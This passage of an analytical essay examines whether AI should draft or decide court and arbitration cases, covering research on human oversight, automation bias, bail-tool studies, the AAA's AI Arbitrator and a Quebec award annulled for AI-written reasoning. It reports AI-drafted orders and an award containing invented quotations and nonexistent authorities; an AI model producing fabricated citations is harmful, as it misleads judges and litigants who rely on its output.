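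A programmer could tell a sentencing system to be more lenient with first offenders who show remorse. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could object that this is another rule, not mercy, and they would have a point about the word. But the offender would get home to his children on the same day either way, and he may not care whether the leniency is called mercy. If the system is as accurate as judges, including about when to be lenient, it lacks only the meaning of an act of mercy.

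Huq objects that the hope of mercy cannot give anyone a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy, which an official may grant or refuse as a favour. But a defendant might have a right to appear before someone capable of mercy without having a right to receive it, just as someone who buys a raffle ticket has a right to be in the draw but no right to win.

The argument about legal change is stronger. D'Amato admitted in 1977 that precedent would stop developing if computers only repeated old decisions. Crootof (2019) names this danger in the title of her paper, *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*. Courts discover that a rule works badly because people bring them cases in which it does. Legislatures could also change the rules whenever they like, and a new rule would reach every machine court at once, but legislators seldom hear about disputes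 as small as one over a gearbox.

This argument is a reason to keep some judges, but it does not require a human in every case. Judges could hear all appeals and one in every 20 small claims, chosen at random, to keep seeing how the rules work in ordinary life. They could then change a rule for both themselves and the machine.

### Huq's case against a general right

European law already has a version of a right to a human decision in Article 22 of the GDPR. American courts have moved in a similar direction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer's risk score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay out of prison. Huq, however, concluded that nothing justifies a general right to a human decision.

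He first considered what such a right would mean. People design every machine-learning system, choose its data and decide how to use it, so they are always involved in some way. The right makes a difference only if it entitles someone to a human judgment after the machine has dealt with their case.

The best example in its favour comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. She was cleared only because one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should be able to insist that such a person review their case.

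Huq replies that a right for Taylor is also a right for everyone else the machine turned down, and that reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A human reviewer reverses 30 of those 50 refusals but also approves 40 of the 950 applicants who did not qualify. Taylor gets a home, but the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 60. If the money for housing is limited, some of those 40 people have taken places from applicants who needed them.

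He also doubts that the people who ask for a review would be those with the best cases. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. And if Taylor's record was wrong because the database was carelessly maintained, correcting the database would help everyone in it, including people who would never think to complain. He worries that reviewing cases one at a time could delay that kind of correction.

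Huq's historical example is federal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places. This is suggestive, but Huq acknowledges that a difference between judges is not necessarily an error. Some judges may have been correcting sentences that the guidelines had made too harsh.

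He also doubts that dignity requires a human judge. Judges have said that people want a human being to listen to them, but a rushed hearing can be humiliating. The official may go through a person's failings in public, and may take a dislike to them. Some people would rather have a machine decide. This is plausible for a benefits claim that takes a few minutes, but less so when a judge spends a morning listening.

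Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. If it gives 500 defendants a 20% chance of missing their court date, about 100 of them should miss it. Such a right would give people grounds to challenge a bad system, which many of them lack today.

His argument is narrower than its title suggests. He was writing about machine-learning tools that use past data to sort large numbers of people, such as those for welfare and bail. He expressly said that many matters courts now resolve at trial were beyond machines, and he thought the American right to a jury would probably prevent a machine from deciding guilt. The gearbox claim, with its unrecorded conversation, was not the kind of case he had in mind. But he based these limits mainly on what the technology could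 do, not on moral principle. Language models can now attempt far more than the tools of 2020, so anyone who accepts his reasoning has to accept that the limits change with the technology.

Other scholars are divided. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the reasons behind Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the article "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to give people more control over what happens to them, and thinks that adding a human to the process is not enough to achieve this. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They reject the common argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly.

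Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have in the past justified them by moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision might become law on that basis even if philosophers never agreed on why anyone should have it.

Huq refutes the idea that everyone is entitled to a human decision-maker in every official decision. He leaves room for a narrower right in cases such as criminal trials, where the arguments from equality and reason-giving are strongest, and he does not show that a court should replace its judges.

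### Do people think AI judges are unfair?

Sumption predicted that people would be less willing to accept an adverse decision from a machine. Researchers have tested a similar claim by asking members of the public to rate imaginary cases.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which participants read a short description of a legal proceeding, such as a bail decision, and rated how fair the procedure was. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand. On average, participants rated the procedure as fairer when the judge was human. The researchers called this difference the "human-AI fairness gap". The term has since entered lawyers' public debates, including Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace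 Them (Yet)*.

Giving the party a hearing before the AI and making its decision easier to understand each narrowed the gap in perceived fairness. With these improvements, people sometimes rated an AI proceeding as no less fair than a human one. This is encouraging for machine courts if the human alternative is a decision on paper with barely any explanation, but less so if a human judge would also have offered a hearing and clear reasons.

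People preferred the human mainly because they expected a more accurate result and more thorough consideration of the case. Doubts about whether the party could have his say, or whether the judge understood his point of view, mattered less. The British judges who spoke about the comfort of being heard might have expected the opposite. If the experiment is right, much of the gap in ratings could disappear once people believed AI was as accurate as a judge.

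Later experiments show that people's trust in an algorithmic judge depends on the type of case. Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, tested 1,822 people in two experiments. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court before one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when a case was emotionally complicated, but technical difficulty did not have the same effect.

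In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) compared four ways of using humans and machines to make decisions about policing, school admissions and the relocation of refugees. People rated decisions made entirely by machine as the least fair. They rated decisions fairest when a machine made a prediction and a human remained heavily involved, even compared with a human working alone. Beliefs about accuracy again explained part of the difference. None of these examples was a court case, but the result suggests the public may like the arrangement most court rules now require, provided the human really takes part.

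All of these participants were judging hypothetical problems that belonged to other people. Someone who has just lost £500 may feel differently about whether a human or a machine decided the case. The participants were also comparing the machine with a human judge they imagined, and they probably didn't imagine waiting 50 weeks for one. And they answered before AI became part of daily life for more than a billion people. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the preference for humans may fade in time, and Huq thinks that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to our children.

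A procedure can also seem fairer without being fairer. If a court added a box where the dealer could type his side, he might think better of the process even if the system ignored every word. Anyone using such experiments to design a machine court should therefore check whether the hearing can change the result, as well as whether people like it. A useful experiment would offer real litigants a machine decision, randomly select which of those who agreed would get one, and ask the losers how they felt.

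### Briggs's democratic question

Briggs argued in a speech at Oxford in May 2026 that judges should not be the ones to settle these questions. He expects people without lawyers to use AI to bring a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims. AI can draft such a claim in seconds, but a judge takes far longer to read it. Summaries and research tools will not save judges enough time. He rules out raising court fees to keep people out, and doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more civil judges while the criminal courts have such a backlog.

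The remaining option is to let AI replace judges in some cases, which he calls a "democratic question". The answer depends on who or what the public wants to decide its disputes and how much it will pay for a human judge. Judges' expertise in judging gives them no special authority over how the country spends its taxes.

Briggs guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human judge if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or be ruined financially. He bases this partly on discussions he had while reviewing the civil courts ten years earlier, and the experiments on emotionally complicated cases lend his guess some support. He expects the line between the two kinds of case to be hard to define and thinks it may move.

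The public can choose sensibly only if it knows how far AI is assisting judges or replacing them. Briggs wants complete openness about this, so that voters do not defend a human system that has disappeared without their noticing. He imagines an AI system that works through a whole case and drafts the judgment, while the judge approves its plan at the start and reviews the draft at the end. He asks whether a litigant who expects a human judge has really had one in such a case.

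Voters who do not expect to be in court might be happy to save money on hearings for tenants behind on rent or people accused of minor crimes. Rights to a fair trial exist partly to stop a majority from doing that. Voters can legitimately choose a cheaper fair procedure over a more personal one, but their support does not make an unfair procedure fair. If the machine court allowed no appeal, or gave no reasons that a loser could challenge, public support would not justify that to the person who had lost.

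Briggs would leave the decision to the public, but he thinks judges should speak up. He firmly believes that human judges and lawyers have a "mainly irreplaceable" role, and he wants them to identify the human qualities that matter and "sell them to the public". He asked academic lawyers to help, because he thinks nobody, including judges, has yet worked out exactly what those qualities are.

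## Does a human with the last word change the outcome?

The human qualities that Briggs wants judges to explain to the public help a litigant only if the judge uses them in deciding the case. Some critics doubt that judges will, though most of these critics do not want machines to decide cases either. They object that requiring a human decision gives false comfort when the human merely approves what the machine proposes. The car dealer would believe that a judge had decided his case when she had only signed the machine's proposal.

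### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, which an agency can get around by having someone sign off. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can provide this oversight.

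He thinks people mostly can't catch an algorithm's mistakes. Governments allow a risky algorithm if a person checks its decisions, but as he reads the research, people accept many bad recommendations and reject many good ones. Requiring a check therefore leaves the risks in place and makes the algorithm look safe. Agencies also usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, so it is odd to expect the same staff to spot its mistakes.

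Green adds that the overseer takes the blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers were careless, but the chief had chosen to give them the system. A judge who signs a bad AI draft could be in the same position if someone else chose the software and set her workload.

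Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case about risk scores in sentencing. Loomis's score came from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's Supreme Court let judges consider such scores if they kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

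Green considers this a contradiction, because a score that can never change a sentence is useless, and one that can will sometimes determine the sentence. The court could answer that a score may carry some weight without being the main reason, but even a little weight is enough to decide a close case, and the judge may not notice. In experiments that Green cites, judges, law students and laypeople who saw risk scores gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

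Vos raised a similar worry about workload in his Sydney lecture. He imagined a judge who receives 1,000 machine decisions, and predicted that pressures of time and money would "inevitably" lead her to approve them. At ten minutes each, she would need about 167 hours to read them, or more than four weeks of full-time work, while the machine might produce the next 1,000 in an afternoon.

Something similar already happens without AI. Los Angeles court staff receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments on debts and spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the creditor should have received less money. In one random sample of 92 requests, six had a defect serious enough for refusal, but the court refused none of them on those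 grounds. The audit's research assistants took 14 minutes per case.

These figures support Vos, but they also suggest that AI is not the root of the problem. Approving a request is quick and refusing it takes work, so busy people approve requests whether a creditor's lawyer or a machine prepared the papers.

### Accepting too much and overriding too much

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, which psychologists call omission and commission errors. In the gearbox case, the judge would make an omission error if an AI summary left out the dealer's message about noise in third gear and she never looked for it. She would make a commission error if she followed the AI against the evidence, for example by signing a draft that says the dealer gave no warning when the message is in front of her.

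Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate on their own and then another with AI advice. In the second estimate, they gave the advice almost as much weight as their own first judgement, and it influenced them more under time pressure.

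In several experiments that Green describes, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Policymakers often hope that explanations will instead help people catch mistakes. This is a particular concern when language models draft judgments, since most of a draft judgment is an explanation of the result.

The opposite failure is to override a sound recommendation. For example, the AI might find for the dealer because his text message really was a warning, and the judge might reverse the result because the buyer seems honest. To an outsider, this looks like independence. Some official guidance treats too much agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it, but this is a poor test because a judge could pass it by changing every tenth draft at random.

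### What happened in bail and sentencing

The best evidence on how judges use machine advice comes from older scoring tools. These tools use a formula to turn a few facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, into a number or a short recommendation for the judge. They are only moderately good at prediction. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports accuracy scores between 0.64 and 0.73 for six bail tools, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

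Virginia's courts began using such scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A score below a cutoff led to a recommendation to keep the offender out of prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just above and just below the cutoff, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those just below it were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. But judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for one, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

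Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Overall, judges locked up nonviolent offenders as often as before, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending had fallen. One reason was that judges often went easy on young people, who got high scores from the tool because they reoffend more. If judges had always followed the tool, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but it rose by four.

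Many people think that youth makes an offender less blameworthy. These judges may have understood the risk but also considered the offender's blame, so an override is not always a mistake. Other overrides are harder to defend. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, Black defendants received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

Bail is a cleaner test because, by law, American judges should consider little except whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions made with an algorithm's recommendations in a large city on or near the American east coast. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Judges overrode the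 algorithm for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for court. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released many more people than others. Angelova and colleagues therefore used the lenient judges' results to estimate how the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge did not score badly merely for being lenient. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 that the tool rated safest would have missed court or been arrested.

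On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the tool. These judges had about as much experience as their colleagues but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, none of which the tool considered. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also released fewer people after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

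*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings from the first randomised trial of such a tool with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in about half of the hearings. In each, the judge chose between demanding cash bail and releasing the person on a signed promise.

| Outcome | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
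|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose release on a promise | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommended cash, judge chose a promise | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a promise, judge chose cash | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the tool about 70% of the time without seeing its advice, and 75.5% of the time after seeing it. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded cash from more people who would have behaved well anyway. A language model also made worse decisions than the judge, though the researchers finished that analysis in 2024.

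Most judges did worse than the tool in the study by Angelova and colleagues, while the judge in Dane County did better than the tool. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers scored decisions. The Dane County tool was marked down for recommending cash too often, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted for differences in strictness before making comparisons. The tools and the judges also differed. Neither result supports a general claim that human discretion improves or harms decisions.

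A judge may also follow a recommendation because it protects her. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with others in which they did not. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if the tool had recommended it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the added accountability did not make their decisions noticeably better.

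Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research and concluded that the tools have had modest effects at most, with no sign so far that judges rely on them too much. These findings contradict the view that judges always defer to machines, but they are less reassuring about AI drafts. A bail judge can quickly reject a score, while a judge who rejects a finished judgment has to write another one.

### When checking adds errors

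Both failures can go into one calculation, which turns Huq's example of housing reviews that added errors into a general rule. Suppose an AI system gets a share e of its cases wrong. The judge who reviews its drafts catches a share c of those errors, but she also changes a share w of the correct results into wrong ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

e·c > (1 − e)·w

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, with invented figures. The judge catches 40% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct results.

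| | AI wrong in 3% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 30 | 10 |
| Errors the judge catches | 12 | 4 |
| Correct results she spoils | about 10 | about 10 |
| Errors after review | about 28 | about 16 |

The same judge, working just as carefully, slightly improves the weaker system's results but worsens the better system's. Review breaks even when e = w ÷ (c + w), which is about 2.4% here. As AI improves, reviewers have to become more reluctant to change its answers, or they will do more harm than good. They may also catch a smaller share of the errors, since it is hard to keep looking for mistakes that almost never appear.

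Data from the Los Angeles experiment with law students allow a rough estimate of when human review stops helping. The AI assistant alone was wrong about 7% of the time, and students using it were wrong about 6% of the time. The students caught more than half of its mistakes but ended up only one point better, so they must have changed around 3% or more of its correct answers to wrong ones. If both rates stayed the same, review would stop helping once the AI's error rate fell below about 6%. The estimate is shaky because the one-point gain could be due to chance.

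The formula also treats all errors as equal. A judge might prevent four tenants from wrongly losing their homes but introduce £20 errors into ten decisions that were correct. Most people would want that review to continue. To account for this, a court could multiply each side of the formula by the average harm of the errors on that side.

### Judges working with language models

The largest recent trial took place in Pakistan, which has 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first group received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training.

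*Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that the assistant, together with appropriate training, raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3% with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments. About 60% of the judges' requests were for information about the law. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that only about a fifth asked the assistant to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning. Judges who had learned to use the assistant used it more for editing and summarising, where it was more reliable.

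That is encouraging for assistive AI, but it does not answer Vos's point. The Pakistani judges chose what to ask and mostly asked for help with their own work, rather than being given 1,000 finished judgments to approve.

The Los Angeles experiment comes closer, because the students reviewed a recommendation on every point. In 18 reviews, the creditor had asked the court for more than its original claim allowed. Students with AI spotted this in 17 of them, and those without it in 11. But in six reviews with gaps in the evidence of who owned the debt, each group caught the problem in only three. Since the assistant helped with one check and not the other, a court would need to measure its effect on each check separately.

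In 2025, two American federal judges issued orders without the check and later withdrew them. A law clerk had used AI to draft Judge Wingate's order in Mississippi, and an intern had used it to prepare Judge Julien Neals's in New Jersey. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

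Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, released letters that October in which both judges said the drafts had gone onto the court record before anyone had reviewed them, FedScoop reported. Neals called the release of his opinion "human error" (Reuters, 2025). Yet both judges had signed the final rulings (The Washington Times, 2025).

R Street Institute's *Due Processing* treats the two orders as examples of automation bias. That may be true of the clerk and the intern, but it is a strange description of the judges, who cannot have trusted a draft too much if they had not read it. They signed decisions without doing the work that a signature is supposed to guarantee. Lawyers in the cases, not the courts, noticed the errors, and a debtor who never replies to a lawsuit has no lawyer to notice them.

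### Ways to make review work

Defenders of human review can fairly say that these orders show the danger of deciding without it. They also have several ideas for improving it, some better supported by evidence than others.

The judge could decide the case before she sees the draft. In ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, the former federal judge Shira Scheindlin described a similar routine with clerks. She said the judge discusses each issue with a clerk, the clerk writes a draft and the judge reviews it carefully. Bloomberg Government reported that another judge, Xavier Rodriguez, wrote his own findings first and then had AI turn them into a draft. In the gearbox case, the judge would read the messages and note "no warning, buyer wins" before opening the AI's draft. If the draft reached a different result, she would have to find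 out why.

Green cites experiments in which people used algorithms better after making a preliminary decision of their own. He calls the method promising and thinks it needs more testing. The pathology experts also made their own estimates first, and they still shifted towards the AI's answer. That shift is only harmful when the AI is wrong, and if a judge wrote down her preliminary decision, the note would at least show whether she had changed her mind. But she has to read the file to make that decision, so the court loses much of the time it hoped to save.

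Courts could also give judges more time for each case. The pathology experiment supports this, since time pressure increased the influence of the advice. The gap between four and 14 minutes in Los Angeles supports it too. But a minimum time would not force anyone to think, since a judge could leave a draft open while she answered email. A limit on the number of drafts a judge receives each day would be harder to evade.

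A better-designed tool can help people review more effectively in the time they have. The Los Angeles assistant supported each recommendation with quotations from the file because earlier research had found that people rely less on wrong advice when they can check it against the evidence. The students' better results with it are the best evidence for any of these practices in legal work, although the experiment did not compare the tool with a version that lacked quotations. Quotations also do little to reveal omissions, since a draft could quote the buyer's messages accurately and leave out the dealer's.

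Some agencies make staff write reasons, or get a supervisor's approval, whenever they override an algorithm. Green lists this among the methods researchers still need to evaluate. CEPEJ advises against it for judges, and it does make agreeing with the algorithm easier than overriding it. A fairer rule would require a short reason whether the judge agrees or disagrees. For example, she could name the best evidence for the losing side and explain why it did not change the result. She would have to open the file to do that honestly, but she could still ask a chatbot to write the reason for her.

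A second person now reviews every draft in Wingate's chambers, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. Neals banned AI and introduced several levels of review. Neither judge has published results. Printing the cases should expose invented ones, but noticing that a draft misstates a real case would still take a careful reader. Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, recommends independently verifying all AI output. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy suspected that judges who delegate much of their work to clerks would not verify it, and advised anyone who loses a case to check the decision for invented material.

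Only audits can show whether the other practices are working. The Los Angeles audit found errors that the court had missed for lack of time. In the bail research, a similar exercise identified which judges improved on the tool and which made things worse. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on discretion suits every judge. They suggest learning from the best judges and, where that fails, finding ways to constrain the weakest. Few courts would welcome the second idea, since it means barring some judges from overruling the tool.

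A court could measure c and w directly by mixing test cases with known answers into a judge's caseload, with errors in some of the drafts. It would then see how many errors she caught and how many correct drafts she changed to wrong ones. The test drafts would never reach a litigant.

Green would require this kind of evidence in advance. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its choice in writing, show that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. This rightly puts the burden on the people who choose the system. But a court should compare the results with what its judges do now, rather than with an ideal judge. The Los Angeles court would be a poor standard, since it refused none of the six requests it should have refused.

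Such tests could also show that human review makes results less accurate. If a system were wrong in only 1% of routine claims and judges wrongly changed 1% of its correct results, the court would make fewer mistakes by letting the drafts take effect unread and auditing a sample. Most current rules would not allow that. Their defenders would then have to justify checking every case on grounds of accountability and fair treatment alone, despite the loss of accuracy.

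## Arbitration: AI drafts the award and a person signs it

Parties can experiment with AI drafts more freely in arbitration than in court, because they choose who decides their dispute and agree on much of the procedure. Arbitration is therefore a good test of where assistance ends. Two businesses can already agree to have an AI system draft their award for a person to check and sign, but a court in Quebec has annulled an award because it found that the arbitrator had let AI do his job.

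An award is also harder to correct than a judgment. In many places the loser cannot appeal just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and has to show a fault in the procedure. So it matters a good deal whether the arbitrator was paying attention.

### How the AI Arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that runs private dispute resolution, opened its AI Arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025. According to Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration body had used an AI tool to generate awards before. The AAA's announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits the tool to construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone. These cases have no live witnesses, so the trial judges' main reason for keeping fact-finding human mostly doesn't apply, although people can also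 lie in documents such as emails.

The AAA trained the system on the reasoning in more than 1,500 of its construction cases (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and experts then helped to refine it. Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* asks which cases these were and who won them. If contractors won most of the old disputes about late paperwork, the system may favour contractors. This tendency could reflect the law or the habits of past arbitrators, and a party who cannot read the awards cannot tell which.

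Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 for extra work. The contractor refuses to pay because their contract required written notice within ten days, and he says he never got one. The roofer points to an email he sent the site manager on the day he started. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and its description of the tool, their case would go roughly like this:

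1. The roofer files his claim and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. If the contractor does not agree to use the system, the AAA refunds the money.
2. The roofer sends in his arguments and documents, the contractor responds, and the roofer may reply. Each has ten business days.
3. The system summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and both men can correct the summaries.
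4. The system picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. Either party may object to him, for example for bias.
5. The system sets out the main issues, such as whether an email to a site manager counts as notice. The arbitrator can edit these, and can comment on the system's analysis of each one.
6. The system drafts an award with brief reasons, which the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite.
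7. The arbitrator signs the award, normally within five business days after the parties' chance to comment ends.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the draft award or the analysis of the issues. The roofer can correct a summary that gets the date of his email wrong, but if the system wrongly concludes that a site manager had no authority to receive notice, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes final. Afterwards the parties can ask him to correct a typing or calculation error, but he may not change his decision on the claim.

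The AAA says on its website that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own", but under its rules the parties agree to let the AI Arbitrator make "a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. The two statements are compatible if "on its own" means without a human signature. In the terms Moor used in 1979, the human arbitrator keeps the power to decide, while the system does most of the investigating and weighing beforehand.

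Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* asks how an arbitrator can check the draft and still save the time the tool is supposed to save. One answer is that writing takes longer than reading. An arbitrator might read the roofer's file in two hours and need another day to write the award, so he could read everything and still finish much sooner. But the fee limits how much reading he is paid to do. If, to invent some figures, $1,500 of the $2,500 went to an arbitrator who charges $400 an hour, it would cover less than four hours. That is plenty of time to read a contract and a dozen emails, but too little for 2,000 pages of invoices.

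### Promised savings and decided cases

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that cases using its AI arbitrator finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. Its website calls these figures "early results", but the AAA gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, three weeks before the launch, so they cannot have come from real cases. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed them to "early testing". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it.

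The AAA has also claimed that the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would reduce the time by 40–50%, about twice the advertised reduction, but it depends on the parties hurrying. If the first response, the three rounds of documents and the award take all the time the rules allow, the case lasts 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the time for commenting on the summaries.

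Little public information is available about what has happened since March. Quinn Emanuel and another law firm, Dechert, expected the AAA to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute later in 2026. The AAA's page about the tool lists prizes from this year but still describes only construction disputes and doesn't mention a decided case. Arbitration is confidential, so the tool could have produced awards that nobody has publicised.

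The slow start is only weak evidence against Vos's prediction that businesses will want machine decisions because they are quick. Few contracts signed before the launch could have named the tool, and once a dispute has begun, the side that gains from delay has a reason to refuse to use it.

To win people over, the AAA has announced a Resolution Simulator, which Dechert expected in June. It uses the same AI reasoning to give one party a non-binding forecast from that party's own papers. This may reassure a nervous roofer, but he could also use it to rehearse his arguments on the system that will draft the award, though without the contractor's reply. A court that uses a public model has the same problem.

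The most informative figure would be how often and how much human arbitrators change the drafts. The AAA could publish that without naming any party.

### The award that cited nothing real

The Quebec dispute was also about a late notice. Centre de Santé Osman provides residential care for adults, and in August 2019 it signed contracts with a public health authority in Montreal. Its first resident did not arrive until July 2022, and it wanted about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for the time in between. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under their agreement, Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024.

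The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten, and the case went to Michel Jeanniot. In July 2025 he heard half a day of argument about the deadline. A month later he ruled that the notice had come too late, and dismissed the claim.

Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan first rejected their argument that a contract may not shorten the three years the law allows for such claims, because an arbitrator's mistake of law is no reason to annul an award in Quebec. He added that the arbitrator might not have been mistaken, since the province's Court of Appeal had already enforced a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

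So Jeanniot could have found real support for his conclusion, but he relied on five authorities that did not exist. One was an article attributed to Frédéric Bachand, a law professor. Three were court decisions whose reference numbers led to cases on unrelated subjects. The last was an arbitration award involving a hospital, which Quebec's legal information service confirmed did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day deadline set by statute, so it did not support his point about contracts either.

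According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, the Canadian case was the first publicly reported one in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

### Why the court called it delegation

Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court annul an award when the arbitrator has not followed the agreed procedure. The health authority pointed out that the Code does not list the use of AI among the grounds for annulment, but Sheehan held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, so handing the decision to someone or something else breaks the agreed procedure.

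Sheehan supported this with a remark by the Court of Appeal that anyone who judges cases knows how often a first impression turns out to be wrong when one tries to write the reasons for it. An arbitrator who lets a machine write the reasons does not test his first impression in this way. Sheehan also relied on the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret, which exists so that the award reflects the arbitrator's opinion alone. And he thought people would lose confidence in arbitration if they could not count on the arbitrator to do the work.

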